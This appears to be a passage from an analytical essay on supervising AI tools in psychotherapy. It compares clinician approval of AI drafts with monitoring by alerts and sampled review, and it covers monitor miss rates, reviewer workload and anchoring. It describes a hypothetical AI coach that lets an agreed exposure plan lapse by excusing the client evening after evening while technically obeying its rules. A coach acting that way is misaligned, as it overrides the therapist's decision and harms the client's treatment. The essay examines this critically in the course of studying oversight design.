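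A miss rate of 69% would be tolerable if the software flagged nearly all the dangerous conversations and missed mostly clumsy wording. But if the harmful replies sound kind, it might flag mostly clumsy wording and miss the dangerous conversations. A single miss rate for "lower quality" conversations can't distinguish these cases, so a clinic would want a separate figure for each kind of harm.

The fourfold difference may be an overestimate. Scult and colleagues don't report whether the reviewers knew which conversations the software had flagged. If they did, automation bias could have made them more likely to find fault with flagged conversations and to pass unflagged ones. For the same reason, the miss rate from the random sample could be too low if the company's reviewers saw the software's scores.

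Scult and colleagues also found that reviewers were less likely to consider a conversation a problem when the evaluator had given it a low score and the safety system had stepped in. They explain that the safety system had already moved many of these conversations towards something more suitable. That may well be right, but a reviewer who sees that software has dealt with a problem may also look less closely for what it left undone.

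### Ten alerts in two weeks

Alerts for danger are easier to study than scores for quality, because a clinician can decide fairly quickly whether someone needs a call. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested an early chatbot from the mental health company Spring Health on 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression. The company paid the participants, who used the chatbot for two weeks. Software monitored every conversation for signs of harm to the user, harm to others or harm from others. The company set the software to high sensitivity, so it would raise an alert even on weak evidence.

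Ten participants, or 8%, triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours, and none met the study's threshold for phoning the participant. Five alerts concerned possible self-harm. These participants had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or had said something like they felt they were a burden, but none had expressed suicidal thoughts. The other alerts came from hypothetical situations, ordinary conflict and similar material.

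The pilot shows that a small team can answer every alert quickly when there are only ten. Two hours is much better than the next morning, but still a long wait for someone in immediate danger. The false alarms over panic resemble those at Grow Therapy, which suggests that software has trouble recognizing when a client who says she is dying means that her heart is racing.

Ten alerts are too few to show that this system's alerts are nearly always false. Even if one in four were real, all ten would be false about 6% of the time. The participants were also at unusually low risk, because the researchers excluded anyone who had reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness, or was currently in psychotherapy. A clinic that offered the chatbot to its therapy clients should expect a larger share of real emergencies.

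The pilot provides even less evidence about how often the software misses danger. To measure that, researchers need to include people who are at risk and check whether the software detects the risk. This study tried to exclude such people. If none of the participants was suicidal, even software that could never detect suicidal risk would have missed nobody. Graupensperger and colleagues also report no clinical review of the conversations that the software passed as safe.

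High sensitivity also has a drawback for reviewers. A clinician who has opened ten alerts and found nothing has reason to expect nothing from the eleventh, much like the therapist reading her two-hundredth good draft. False alerts can do other harm too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which erroneous alerts led to more prescribing errors overall.

Mackworth's finding about feedback suggests a remedy that would work for both designs. A clinic could mix test cases in with the real ones, such as an invented conversation in which a client hints at suicide, or a draft that contains a known error and that the system would never send. It would then tell the reviewer immediately whether she had caught the problem. Airport screening software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The tests would keep reviewers alert and measure how often they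 miss errors, at least of the kinds the clinic planted.

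## How much clinician time each design takes

Approving drafts, answering alerts and running test cases all take clinicians' time, which is already scarce. Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every output cannot work at the scale of Grow Therapy's coach. Whether they are right depends on what the clinician reviews and whether the client has to wait for the review.

### A formula for each design

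In a human-in-the-loop design, the clinician time is

N × m

where N is the number of outputs and m is the minutes she spends reviewing each one. If the AI drafts something she would otherwise have written, such as a session note, she can subtract the time that writing it would have taken. A coach's late-night replies bring no such saving, because no therapist would have been writing them.

The client also pays, by waiting. Suppose a therapist reviews drafts at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays. A message sent at a random moment falls in a gap between two reviews and waits, on average, for half of that gap. Long gaps catch more messages than short ones, so the average wait is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total. Each week has five gaps of 9 hours, four of 15 hours and a weekend gap of 63 hours:

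(5 × 9² + 4 × 15² + 63²) / (2 × 168) ≈ 15.7 hours

The weekend accounts for three-quarters of this.

In a human-on-the-loop design, the clinician time is

A × a + S × r + U

Here A is the number of alerts, and a is the minutes each one takes. S is the number of conversations that clinicians read as a sample, and r is the minutes spent on each. U is the time spent on upkeep, which includes writing the coach's instructions, testing new versions and adjusting the alert thresholds. Upkeep grows little as clients join, but the other terms grow with use.

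### Grow Therapy's numbers

The coach had 352,649 conversations in ten months, or about 1,160 a day. Scult and colleagues don't say how long a clinician needs to read one, but at an assumed five minutes each, reading them all would take about 97 hours a day. That would require twelve people reading full-time, seven days a week, so sampling looks like the only sensible choice.

But at least 12,500 Grow Therapy therapists have a client who uses the coach. Divided among them, the conversations come to about 28 each over the ten months, or fewer than three a month. The average therapist could read all of their clients' conversations in about 15 minutes a month.

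Having treating therapists read their own clients' conversations also scales well. New therapists bring their own clients, so the number of readers grows with the number of conversations, while a central quality team has to hire more reviewers to keep up. Total volume therefore doesn't rule out having treating therapists read every conversation, which would still be a human-on-the-loop design.

Therapists can't practically approve each reply while the client waits, because a therapist with three conversations a month can't know when they will come. If she reviewed drafts twice a day, a chat with eight replies would take four working days. Grow Therapy could instead pay a central team to approve replies. If a chat lasts 15 minutes and an approver follows one at a time, the team would work 290 hours a day, with an average of twelve people on duty around the clock and more in the evenings. This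 would be expensive but possible, though the approvers would be strangers to the client.

Therapists with many active clients would also have more to read than the average. If ten of a therapist's clients each talked to the coach three times a week, she would have 30 conversations to read each week, which would take two and a half hours. She might reasonably read only some of them. Scult and colleagues don't report how the conversations are spread among therapists, so it is hard to tell how common this workload is.

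Nor do they report the number of alerts, the minutes per review or the hours that staff spend on upkeep, so the formula for supervision can only be worked with invented numbers. Suppose 2% of conversations trigger an alert that takes ten minutes, clinicians read another 5% at five minutes each, and three people work full-time on upkeep. The daily total is then:

- about 4 hours for alerts
- about 5 hours for sampled reading
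- 24 hours for upkeep

That makes 33 hours, a third of the time needed to read everything. Most of that time is upkeep, so a small service would save nothing. A clinic with 20 conversations a day could read them all in 100 minutes. With these numbers, supervision takes less time than reading everything only above roughly 300 conversations a day. A small clinic would need to buy the tool from a company that spreads the upkeep over many customers.

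The saving also depends on how much clinicians read. With a fourfold difference between flagged and unflagged conversations, software had to flag about 70% of conversations to catch 90% of the poor ones. If clinicians read that many, the daily total rises to about 96 hours and the saving disappears. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the chatbot Clare is designed to over-flag content for human review, which is safer but adds to the reviewers' work.

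### What guided internet therapy took before generative AI

Therapists were using software to save time long before conversational language models existed. In guided internet-delivered CBT, a client works through written lessons and exercises, usually one module a week, and a therapist sends short messages of feedback and encouragement. Clinicians write the lessons once and every later client can use them, so N in the formula for approval stops growing with the number of clients. Any AI tool claimed to save time should be compared with this treatment as well as with weekly sessions.

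*Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) reviews 54 studies of such programmes, most of them from Australia and Sweden. Therapists spent a median of 146 minutes per client over a course of about ten weeks, or roughly 15 minutes a week. The mean was 215 minutes because a few programmes took far more time. By comparison, standard individual CBT takes 450 to 900 minutes of direct contact, according to the review. In one cited trial, on health anxiety, therapists spent 78% less time on internet treatment than on face-to-face treatment.

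Times in individual trials were similar. In *Cost-effectiveness of internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy and physical exercise for depression*, psychologists spent 194 minutes with each participant, or about 16 minutes a week. Online therapists in *The unified protocol as an internet-based intervention for emotional disorders* spent about 24 minutes a week. The lowest figure was in *Internet-versus group-administered cognitive behaviour therapy for panic disorder in a psychiatric setting*, where therapists spent 35 minutes per patient over the whole course, compared with six hours per patient in group therapy. The 35 minutes included only time spent answering emails.

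These figures are generally incomplete, because 48 of the 54 studies in the review counted only direct work with the client, such as messages, calls and monitoring progress. To see what the studies had left out, Brunner and colleagues asked nine therapists at an internet clinic in Bergen, Norway, to record their time on 95 patients for a week. The therapists spent 55 minutes per patient that week, 15 of them on the treatment platform and the rest on interviews, phone calls, records and referrals. At that rate, a twelve-week course would take about 11 hours per patient.

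The Bergen figure of eleven hours falls within the 450 to 900 minutes (7.5 to 15 hours) for ordinary CBT, but the two aren't comparable because only the Bergen figure includes time spent on records and referrals. The Bergen figure also comes from one clinic in one week.

The Bergen figures suggest how much time AI drafting could save. If software wrote every message and nobody had to check it, therapists would save at most 15 of the 55 minutes. Six of the therapists later recorded their off-platform work in more detail, and about 30% of it went on medical records, which is roughly 12 more minutes a week. Perfect drafts of both messages and records might therefore halve the workload, but the time therapists spend checking them would reduce that saving.

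Adding software can also increase the workload. The highest figure in the review, 1,198 minutes per client, comes from a Dutch service that combined online modules with face-to-face sessions. Its therapists spent more time than they did on face-to-face treatment alone. The researchers attributed this to a lack of guidance, which led therapists to treat the modules as an extra. A coach that clients use between weekly sessions is also an addition to treatment. Unless it shortens treatment, any reading it creates is new work for the therapist, and the argument for using it should be that it improves support while taking a little more of the therapist's time.

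### Do drafts save time?

Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) say in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* that reading what patients have written and writing back limit how many people internet CBT can reach. An AI draft shortens only the writing. The therapist still has to read the patient's message, and also has to read the draft.

Researchers have timed clinicians' work with AI most carefully in general medicine. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies to patients from 122 physicians, some of whom had access to AI drafts. Among the 25 who received the drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, while median reply time fell from 70 seconds to 60, then rose to 65. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*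 summarises the result as longer reading times, unchanged reply times and longer replies.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a similar tradeoff at a hospital. Clinicians chose the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages, and those who kept a good part of it wrote faster. But they spent longer reading before they began, so their total time on messages was about the same.

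A small test also found no time savings with longer documents, where there might have been more time to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own, but their review time did not change. They were responsible for the contents, so they still checked everything. Three physicians are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a therapist signing a session note would have the same reason to check everything.

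These results suggest that thorough checking conflicts with saving time in the approval design. A clinician who checks a draft fully may spend nearly as long as she would writing it herself, so if she saves a lot of time, she may be checking less.

AI drafts may save therapists more time than they save physicians, because a physician's reply takes about a minute to write, while a therapist's weekly feedback on a module can take much longer. Waiting for approval is also less of a problem for the client, because she isn't in the middle of a chat. Some of the Swedish programmes in Brunner and colleagues' review promise an answer within 36 hours on weekdays, which leaves plenty of time to check a draft. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* describes a trial in which a language model drafts feedback during a nine-week programme, and psychologists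 review it before participants receive it.

AI assistance may also make clinicians' work feel easier without saving them time, which is useful but doesn't free up appointments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings from AI drafts, though many clinicians felt less burdened. In *CAIA in Practice* (2026), a field study of text-based online counselling, counsellors kept at least one panel of AI suggestions open during 53% of their typing sessions. Some said the suggestions made it easier to start writing, while others found the AI's hypotheses about clients superficial.

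### ieso's programme for anxiety

The British company ieso provides therapy for NHS Talking Therapies, a public programme for anxiety and depression. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of ieso's six-module app with 299 adults who had generalised anxiety. A chatbot led them through exercises, mostly choosing from replies that clinicians had written in advance. Clinicians assessed each participant at the start, followed up signs of risk, and offered appointments on request and at the end.

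Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes in sessions with each participant. Palmer and colleagues calculate that this is about a quarter of the time for a typical course of treatment in the United Kingdom, and an eighth of the international average. The breakdown is more informative:

| Type of session | Number | Average length | Minutes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | 299 | 66 minutes | 66 |
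| Review during the programme | 47 | 32 minutes | 5 |
| Discharge appointment | 173 | 44 minutes | 25 |

Nearly all the clinician time came before or after the programme. During it, clinicians spent an average of five minutes per participant in review appointments, and most participants had no review appointments.

Anxiety among the app's users fell by 5.4 points on the GAD-7, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Similar patients improved by 6.0 points with face-to-face CBT and by 6.6 with CBT delivered by typed messages. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a shortfall of less than 1.8 points as acceptable. The app met that standard against face-to-face CBT and narrowly missed it against typed CBT.

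These are good results for so little clinician time, but the study has limitations. ieso built the app and ran the study, and it did not assign participants to treatments at random. Participants could earn up to £60 in vouchers, partly for completing modules. The study also excluded people with OCD, panic disorder, PTSD, more severe depression or a significant risk of harm, who would probably have needed more clinician time.

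The app's 97 minutes of clinician time is not clearly less than older internet CBT took. It is below the median of 146 minutes in Brunner and colleagues' review, but several programmes without a chatbot took less than 97, and the studies measured clinician time differently. The app's low clinician time may be due more to its prewritten lessons than to AI.

### Limbic Care in group therapy

Limbic Care is an app that turns CBT worksheets into conversations with a language model. Therapists assign the exercises, and clients do them between sessions. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 244 patients in group CBT at five NHS Talking Therapies services. The 150 who chose the app attended more sessions than the 94 who used ordinary worksheets. Their dropout rate was 23 percentage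 points lower, and their reliable recovery rate was 21 points higher.

Habicht and colleagues suggest that the app may save clinical time by reducing missed appointments, but they didn't measure therapists' time. In group therapy, clinicians still run the session when one member is absent, so better attendance would save little time. In individual therapy, a missed appointment wastes an hour, but a client who attends more sessions also uses more of her therapist's time.

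Patients chose whether to use the app, so those who did may have been keener patients who would have attended more anyway. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the app. They estimate that it generates £228 of value per patient by multiplying the 21-point difference in recovery by the usual cost of a recovery, which assumes that the app caused the whole difference.

A later randomised trial gives some reason to doubt it. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, members of the public with symptoms of anxiety or depression used either Limbic Care or a digital workbook for six weeks. Those using the app spent 3.8 times as long on the material as those using the workbook, but symptoms fell by a similar amount in both groups. These participants weren't in group therapy, so the app might still help people who are.

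### Work that moves to someone else

Some of the time saved for clinicians is spent by other staff instead. ieso's figure of 97 minutes excludes the fortnightly calls that every participant received from research coordinators, whom *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety* describes as nonclinical. If a participant had four calls of ten minutes each, coordinators spent 40 minutes with her during the programme, eight times as long as clinicians did in review appointments.

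*Internet Treatment for Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Robinson, Titov and colleagues, 2010) compared internet CBT supported by a clinician with the same programme supported by a technician whom a clinician supervised. The programme took about 80 minutes of staff time per participant, and the technician passed only 10% of participants to the clinician. A service short of therapists gains a lot from this arrangement, but it should still include the technician's hours in the cost.

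Alerts at night are harder to delegate. Someone has to be available even if no alert comes, and covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. A large company can spread those hours over many thousands of clients. A therapist in a small practice has to check her phone at midnight or leave the alert until morning, and the formula for supervision doesn't include the interrupted sleep or the delay.

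Therapists may not be paid for reading transcripts. For a therapist paid by the session, the quarter of an hour a month that the average Grow Therapy clinician would need is a minor nuisance, but two and a half hours a week is worth about three sessions' income. She then has a strong incentive to skim the summary instead, while the client may believe that her therapist has read the conversation. Brunner and colleagues note that therapists also have to enter the same information twice if the software doesn't connect to the clinic's records.

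Employers may also fill the time that AI saves with more clients. Suppose drafting tools save a therapist ten minutes a week on each of 25 clients. She gains about four hours, which she could spend reading conversations properly, but her employer could give her four more clients instead. That would benefit people on a waiting list, as Palmer and colleagues point out. But each new client brings more drafts and alerts, so she has less time to check each one. Brunner and colleagues warn that services can't increase efficiency without limit, and cite a large survey that linked high caseloads and paperwork to burnout among mental health staff. A clinic that counts on therapists to supervise an AI tool therefore needs to set aside paid hours for that work before it decides how many clients each therapist can take.

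## Who directs treatment and where clinical judgement is exercised

A therapist can have paid time to check an AI tool's work and still have little say over treatment. In a human-in-the-loop design she can veto each output, but she starts from the AI's draft, and her employer may expect her to accept most drafts unchanged. In a human-on-the-loop design she can set goals and limits, but many smaller judgements pass to the people who write the system's instructions and set its alert thresholds and scoring rules.

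### One decision in both designs

Suppose a therapist has to decide whether a client with panic disorder should begin exposure exercises this week. In the first exercise, she would run on the spot for a minute and let her heart pound without sitting down or checking her pulse. The client has agreed to the plan, but her mother went into hospital on Sunday and she has slept badly since. She may be too exhausted to benefit from the exercise. She may also be using a bad week as a reason to avoid it, and avoidance is a large part of what keeps panic disorder going.

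In a human-in-the-loop design, the therapist must approve a plan drafted by AI before it takes effect. Suppose a planning tool reads a client's questionnaires and past notes before a session. The client's anxiety score has risen, so the tool drafts a plan that postpones exposure for a week and substitutes relaxation. The therapist can question the client, watch the client's face when the exposure exercise comes up, and reject the delay. But where the therapist might have started by asking what the client needs, she is now looking for a reason to overrule a recommendation that sounds sensible, and she may not find one if she has only four minutes before the session.

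In a human-on-the-loop design, a therapist might decide that a client is ready to begin exposure, with an AI coach supporting the exercise at home. One evening the client writes that she can't face it tonight. The coach could encourage her to try for twenty seconds, or it could reply that rest matters too and offer a breathing exercise. If it gives the second reply every evening, the client won't have begun exposure that week, even though nobody decided to postpone it.

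An AI coach's reply to a client depends largely on people who have never met the client. A psychologist may have written the instruction to offer something calming when a client is distressed, and an engineer may have set the threshold for "distressed". If the rubric for testing the coach rewards warmth and ignores the treatment plan, versions that excuse clients from planned work will score well. Grow Therapy forbids its coach to adjust a treatment plan, but a coach could obey that rule and still let the plan lapse by excusing a client from the work evening after evening. A therapist who can only turn the coach on or off can't tell it to press the client a little harder.

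In the second design, the therapist arguably has more freedom over the main decision, because she makes it without first seeing a draft, but she has much less control over the small decisions that determine whether the client follows it.

### Starting from a draft

People usually adjust their judgement too little from a first suggestion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A therapist can read a draft attentively and improve it in several places, but still end up with a version closer to it than what she would have written on her own.

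In the Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, a licensed psychologist reviewed all the AI-drafted messages for approval and changed none. The 88 participants received about one message a week for up to nine weeks.

The psychologist could veto the AI's drafts but never did, possibly because the drafts were good. Social anxiety fell by a similar amount whether the feedback came from the AI or from a person. But the trial stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and could not rule out that the AI feedback was worse by more than the margin the researchers had set. Ten of the thirteen human therapists were students in their final semester of clinical training, so the comparison was not very demanding. Even if the drafts were good, a psychologist writing hundreds of messages from scratch would surely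 have made some different choices, so in effect the model directed the feedback.

Clinicians don't always follow AI so closely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better if they had adopted its answers. But they could choose when to consult it, whereas a planning tool can show a therapist its answer before she has started thinking.

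The order in which clinicians form a judgement and consult the model may therefore matter a good deal. This is another reason to follow the advice of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's work group, which tells clinicians to think first. *Augmentation or erosion?* draws a similar distinction, which the reviewer has not tested. A planning tool could enforce this order by hiding its recommendation until the therapist has recorded her own.

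In MedCity News' *From Copilots to Clinical Judgment*, two executives of InStride Health, which treats young people with anxiety and OCD, describe a similar sequence for intake. A clinician first judges whether the patient suits the service, and an AI system then makes its own recommendation. If the two disagree, a second AI system provides another assessment and a human supervisor decides.

This protects the clinician's first judgement from anchoring, but it also makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing. A clinician whose supervisor has sided with the AI several times may start guessing its answer. The executives welcome higher rates of agreement because agreement leaves clinicians more time for difficult cases. But the rate would also rise if clinicians gave up arguing, and the article offers no results that could distinguish this from genuine agreement.

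### Judgement that moves into the rules

The InStride executives want clinical and technical leaders to exercise some of the judgement in advance by settling which decisions AI should make, which people should make and which need both. They also expect disagreements to help "calibrate clinicians" as well as improve the AI and its rules.

There is a reasonable argument for using written rules to guide some clinical decisions. Two experienced clinicians can reach different conclusions about the same patient, sometimes only because the criteria were unclear or their training differed. A company can inspect and correct a written rule much more easily than a therapist's habits. For example, a therapist who dislikes causing distress might put off exposure therapy for months without noticing, and a rule that she be asked about the delay after three weeks would help the client.

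But the people who write the rule have to think about clients in general, and the therapist may not know what threshold they set. If she doesn't, she can't question it as she could question a colleague who would postpone exposure. Designers also influence a planning tool's drafts, so their judgement still affects treatment even when the therapist has to approve each draft. Approval does let her see the draft before it affects her client.

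Companies could give therapists back some of this control without requiring them to approve every reply. They could show therapists the coach's main instructions and let them add their own for a particular client. For the client with panic disorder, the therapist might write: "If she wants to skip the exercise, ask her to try for twenty seconds first, unless her mother is worse."

### What therapists want to keep

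In *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026), Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 licensed psychotherapists practising in the United States and asked them directly about control. They recruited the therapists through professional mailing lists, LinkedIn and personal contacts, and spoke to each by video for about an hour between January and May 2025. They then coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes. Two other researchers independently coded some of the same transcripts.

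Participants in Kuang and colleagues' study mostly used AI for supporting work. Six had used it to create homework, four to write clinical notes and three to help formulate treatment plans. They trusted it when they could choose the inputs, edit the output and delete what they didn't want, which the researchers call the "hand on the wheel" rule. One participant trusted a note-taking tool because it let users delete transcripts, and would have stopped trusting it if the company had removed that feature.

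They were much less willing to let AI interpret a client's problems. One, who relied on people for that, said, "I don’t ask ChatGPT to conceptualize my clients." The researchers conclude that a human in the loop is "necessary but not sufficient", because therapists also want to keep authority over interpretation, ethical responsibility and the primacy of the relationship with the client. A right of veto would not be enough, because a therapist who spends her day correcting an AI's case formulations has lost much of her role.

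Many interview participants, though, were happy for clients to use AI for journaling or homework as long as they could discuss it in therapy. Some wanted to ask about it at intake, as they might ask about social media. None of this requires a therapist to approve each reply, and it fits a human-on-the-loop design in which the therapist reads the conversations and raises anything important at the next session.

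Kuang and colleagues also doubt that careful prompting gives therapists as much control as they feel they have. Suppose a therapist suspects that a client's panic is really about the client's mother, and asks a chatbot to develop the idea. The chatbot may produce a persuasive formulation because she suggested it. Although she directed the chatbot throughout, she would then have received only a better-written version of her own opinion.

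The sample was small, and the volunteers may have been more interested in AI than most therapists. Fourteen of the 18 had no more than ten years' experience. The researchers didn't record their therapeutic orientation, which could matter because a CBT therapist might accept AI homework more readily than a psychoanalyst. Some participants also feared that insurers would push AI as a cheap substitute for therapy, but their fears don't show how often employers or insurers actually put pressure on therapists. Therapists' preferences about control also don't show which design is better for clients.

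### Relational, adaptive and accountability functions

Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, set out what they think therapists should keep doing as AI takes on more of the work. They describe eight functions in three groups:

- **Relational functions** include challenging a client at the right moment, repairing the relationship after a misunderstanding, and staying with someone's suffering without hurrying to fix it.
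- **Adaptive functions** are adjusting the pace and intensity of treatment, and reducing its demands when they exceed what the client can manage.
- **Accountability functions** are taking responsibility for uncertain decisions and coordinating care beyond the session.

Under their proposed division of labour, a language model can detect that the client missed the exercise, but the therapist interprets why. The cause could be ordinary fluctuation, avoidance, too heavy a burden, or trouble between client and therapist. By this standard, the coach went too far in telling the client to rest, because it had assumed that tiredness was the cause.

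In both designs, the therapist runs the sessions, where she does most of her relational work. The designs differ in how they handle messages between sessions. A therapist who approves messages can rewrite a gentle draft to challenge the client, using what she knows about how that client takes criticism. If a reply goes out without her review, that judgement is left to the model, and Cross and colleagues think current models tend to reassure clients when treatment requires some challenge.

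For the adaptive functions, the better design depends on how quickly the treatment has to change. Approval suits week-to-week changes, such as postponing exposure. It can't help a client who is halfway through an exposure exercise at nine in the evening and wants to know whether to stop. An on-the-loop coach can answer her, but it has only her typed words and can't see that she is holding on to a chair. Cross and colleagues think a therapist is needed to spot such avoidance and to tell useful distress from too much distress. If they are right, the therapist should be present for the first exposure exercises, and the client should repeat them at home only once both know how she reacts. Even then, someone has to know her circumstances. Cross and colleagues give the example of a person with PTSD in a high-crime neighbourhood, for whom the standard advice to go out at night could be dangerous.

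Approval makes it clearest who took a decision, but a therapist who approves forty drafts in her lunch break is accountable for judgements she hardly made. Cross and colleagues argue that services, developers and regulators should share accountability when therapists lack the time or authority to challenge an AI. The division of accountability is easier to defend in a human-on-the-loop design, because the therapist can answer for offering the coach to this client and for how she used its alerts, and the company for the coach's instructions.

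The framework comes from its proposers' clinical experience and reading, not from a systematic review, a formal consensus process or an experiment, and they present it as a source of hypotheses. They also admit that not every therapist shows these skills consistently and that some clients may not need them. One test they suggest is to have experts rate responses from therapists, language models and the two together, without knowing the source. Until someone does this, the claim that these functions need a human rests largely on therapists' judgement.

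### Does using AI weaken clinical skill?

A therapist can overrule a draft or recognise a bad conversation only if she could have done better herself. One of the interviewed therapists, who also teaches and likes using AI for notes, worried that trainees would never learn to write their own. Loss of skill also came up in comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries, reported in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026). Commenting was optional, so the survey can't show how common the worry is.

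*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a commentary by van Zyl (2026), explains how therapists who use AI might lose skill. Writing a note makes a therapist think the session through, so if she only edits the AI's version, she may reflect less and remember less. But van Zyl argues mainly from medicine and from studies of the general population. No study seems to have directly measured therapists' skill before and after they use AI. The introduction to *Borrowed or kept?*, a study of unaided reasoning after AI use, calls the wider evidence suggestive but not yet enough to establish a loss.

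The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without this software before and after they had become used to it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

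This was an observational study of two periods, so something else may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

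| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but it almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Nobody got significantly worse, but the trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

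Other work on colonoscopy is more encouraging. A letter about another study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, link AI-assisted training to better performance later, though they studied only six doctors. Overall, the evidence shows that loss of skill is possible, but not that it is usual.

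The risk that doctors lose skill by relying on software to spot polyps applies only partly to therapy. Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that doctors use continuously while the software is on. A therapist whose clients use a coach between sessions still spends her working week listening, asking questions and deciding what to do next, so she keeps practising most of her skills. The comparison is closer if software drafts her case formulations, because she then stops practising the reasoning she needs to check them. The risk is therefore probably greater in a human-in-the-loop design that drafts clinical judgements than in a human-on-the-loop design that supports homework. However, a therapist in a supervisory role who relies on alerts for suicide risk may also get out of the habit of asking clients about it.

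An experienced therapist might recover a neglected skill with a few weeks' practice, but a trainee who has always started from AI drafts never learned it. A training clinic could have trainees write the formulation before seeing the AI's version, which would also reduce anchoring.

### AI feedback as training

AI can also give therapists practice they wouldn't otherwise get. Supervisors often rely on trainees' own accounts of their sessions, and trainees may leave out the parts that went badly. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 sources on tools that simulate clients, score sessions or suggest improvements.

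In the most relevant experiment in their review, Tanana and colleagues had 151 people who were not therapists practise with a simulated client called ClientBot, and randomly assigned them to receive automated feedback or none. One skill they measured was reflection, in which a counsellor restates what the client has said to show understanding. The share of reflections was 91% higher in the group with feedback, and still 76% higher after the researchers switched the feedback off. Most of the gain therefore survived without the AI, which is the opposite of what critics fear. However, software did the scoring, and using more reflections doesn't necessarily make someone a better therapist.

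Counsellors may learn the wrong things when they practise without feedback. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), 94 novice counsellors talked to simulated patients in a 75-minute online session, and half of them also received structured AI feedback. Those without feedback became less empathic, while those with feedback did not. The researchers suggest that the counsellors without feedback were learning from how the patients reacted. The simulated patients were sceptical of suggestions, so these counsellors made fewer inappropriate ones, but the patients reacted no differently to empathy, so the counsellors had no reason to keep showing it.

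It is less clear that clients benefit. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a German trial in which some trainee therapists received feedback on their competence from human raters while treating people with depression. The feedback made them more competent, but their clients' depression did not improve more than that of other clients. AI feedback may well have the same limit. Da Silva and colleagues also warn against treating trainees' greater confidence as evidence of skill.

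When AI feedback comes after a session, the therapist has already made that session's treatment decisions herself. Whoever writes the scoring rules can still influence later sessions. If the rules add points for warmth and reflection but none for keeping a frightened client to an agreed exposure exercise, therapists who learn from the feedback may become more likely to postpone exposure.

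## What each design does to the therapeutic alliance

When a therapist asks a client with panic disorder to run on the spot until her heart pounds, she does it partly because she trusts the therapist. Both designs bring software into that relationship. When a therapist approves AI drafts, the client still deals only with the therapist, but a program wrote some of the messages she receives. When an AI coach talks to the client under supervision, she may grow attached to the coach as well, and her therapist can often read what she tells it.

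### How much the alliance matters

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the outcome of face-to-face therapy. The alliance is therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278 squared). If both follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of clients with a below-average alliance.

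The link is modest but consistent in direction, with only 2% of the samples showing a negative correlation. The correlation was almost the same for internet therapy as for in-person therapy. Its size varied a good deal between studies, and it was smaller for clients with eating disorders or substance use problems.

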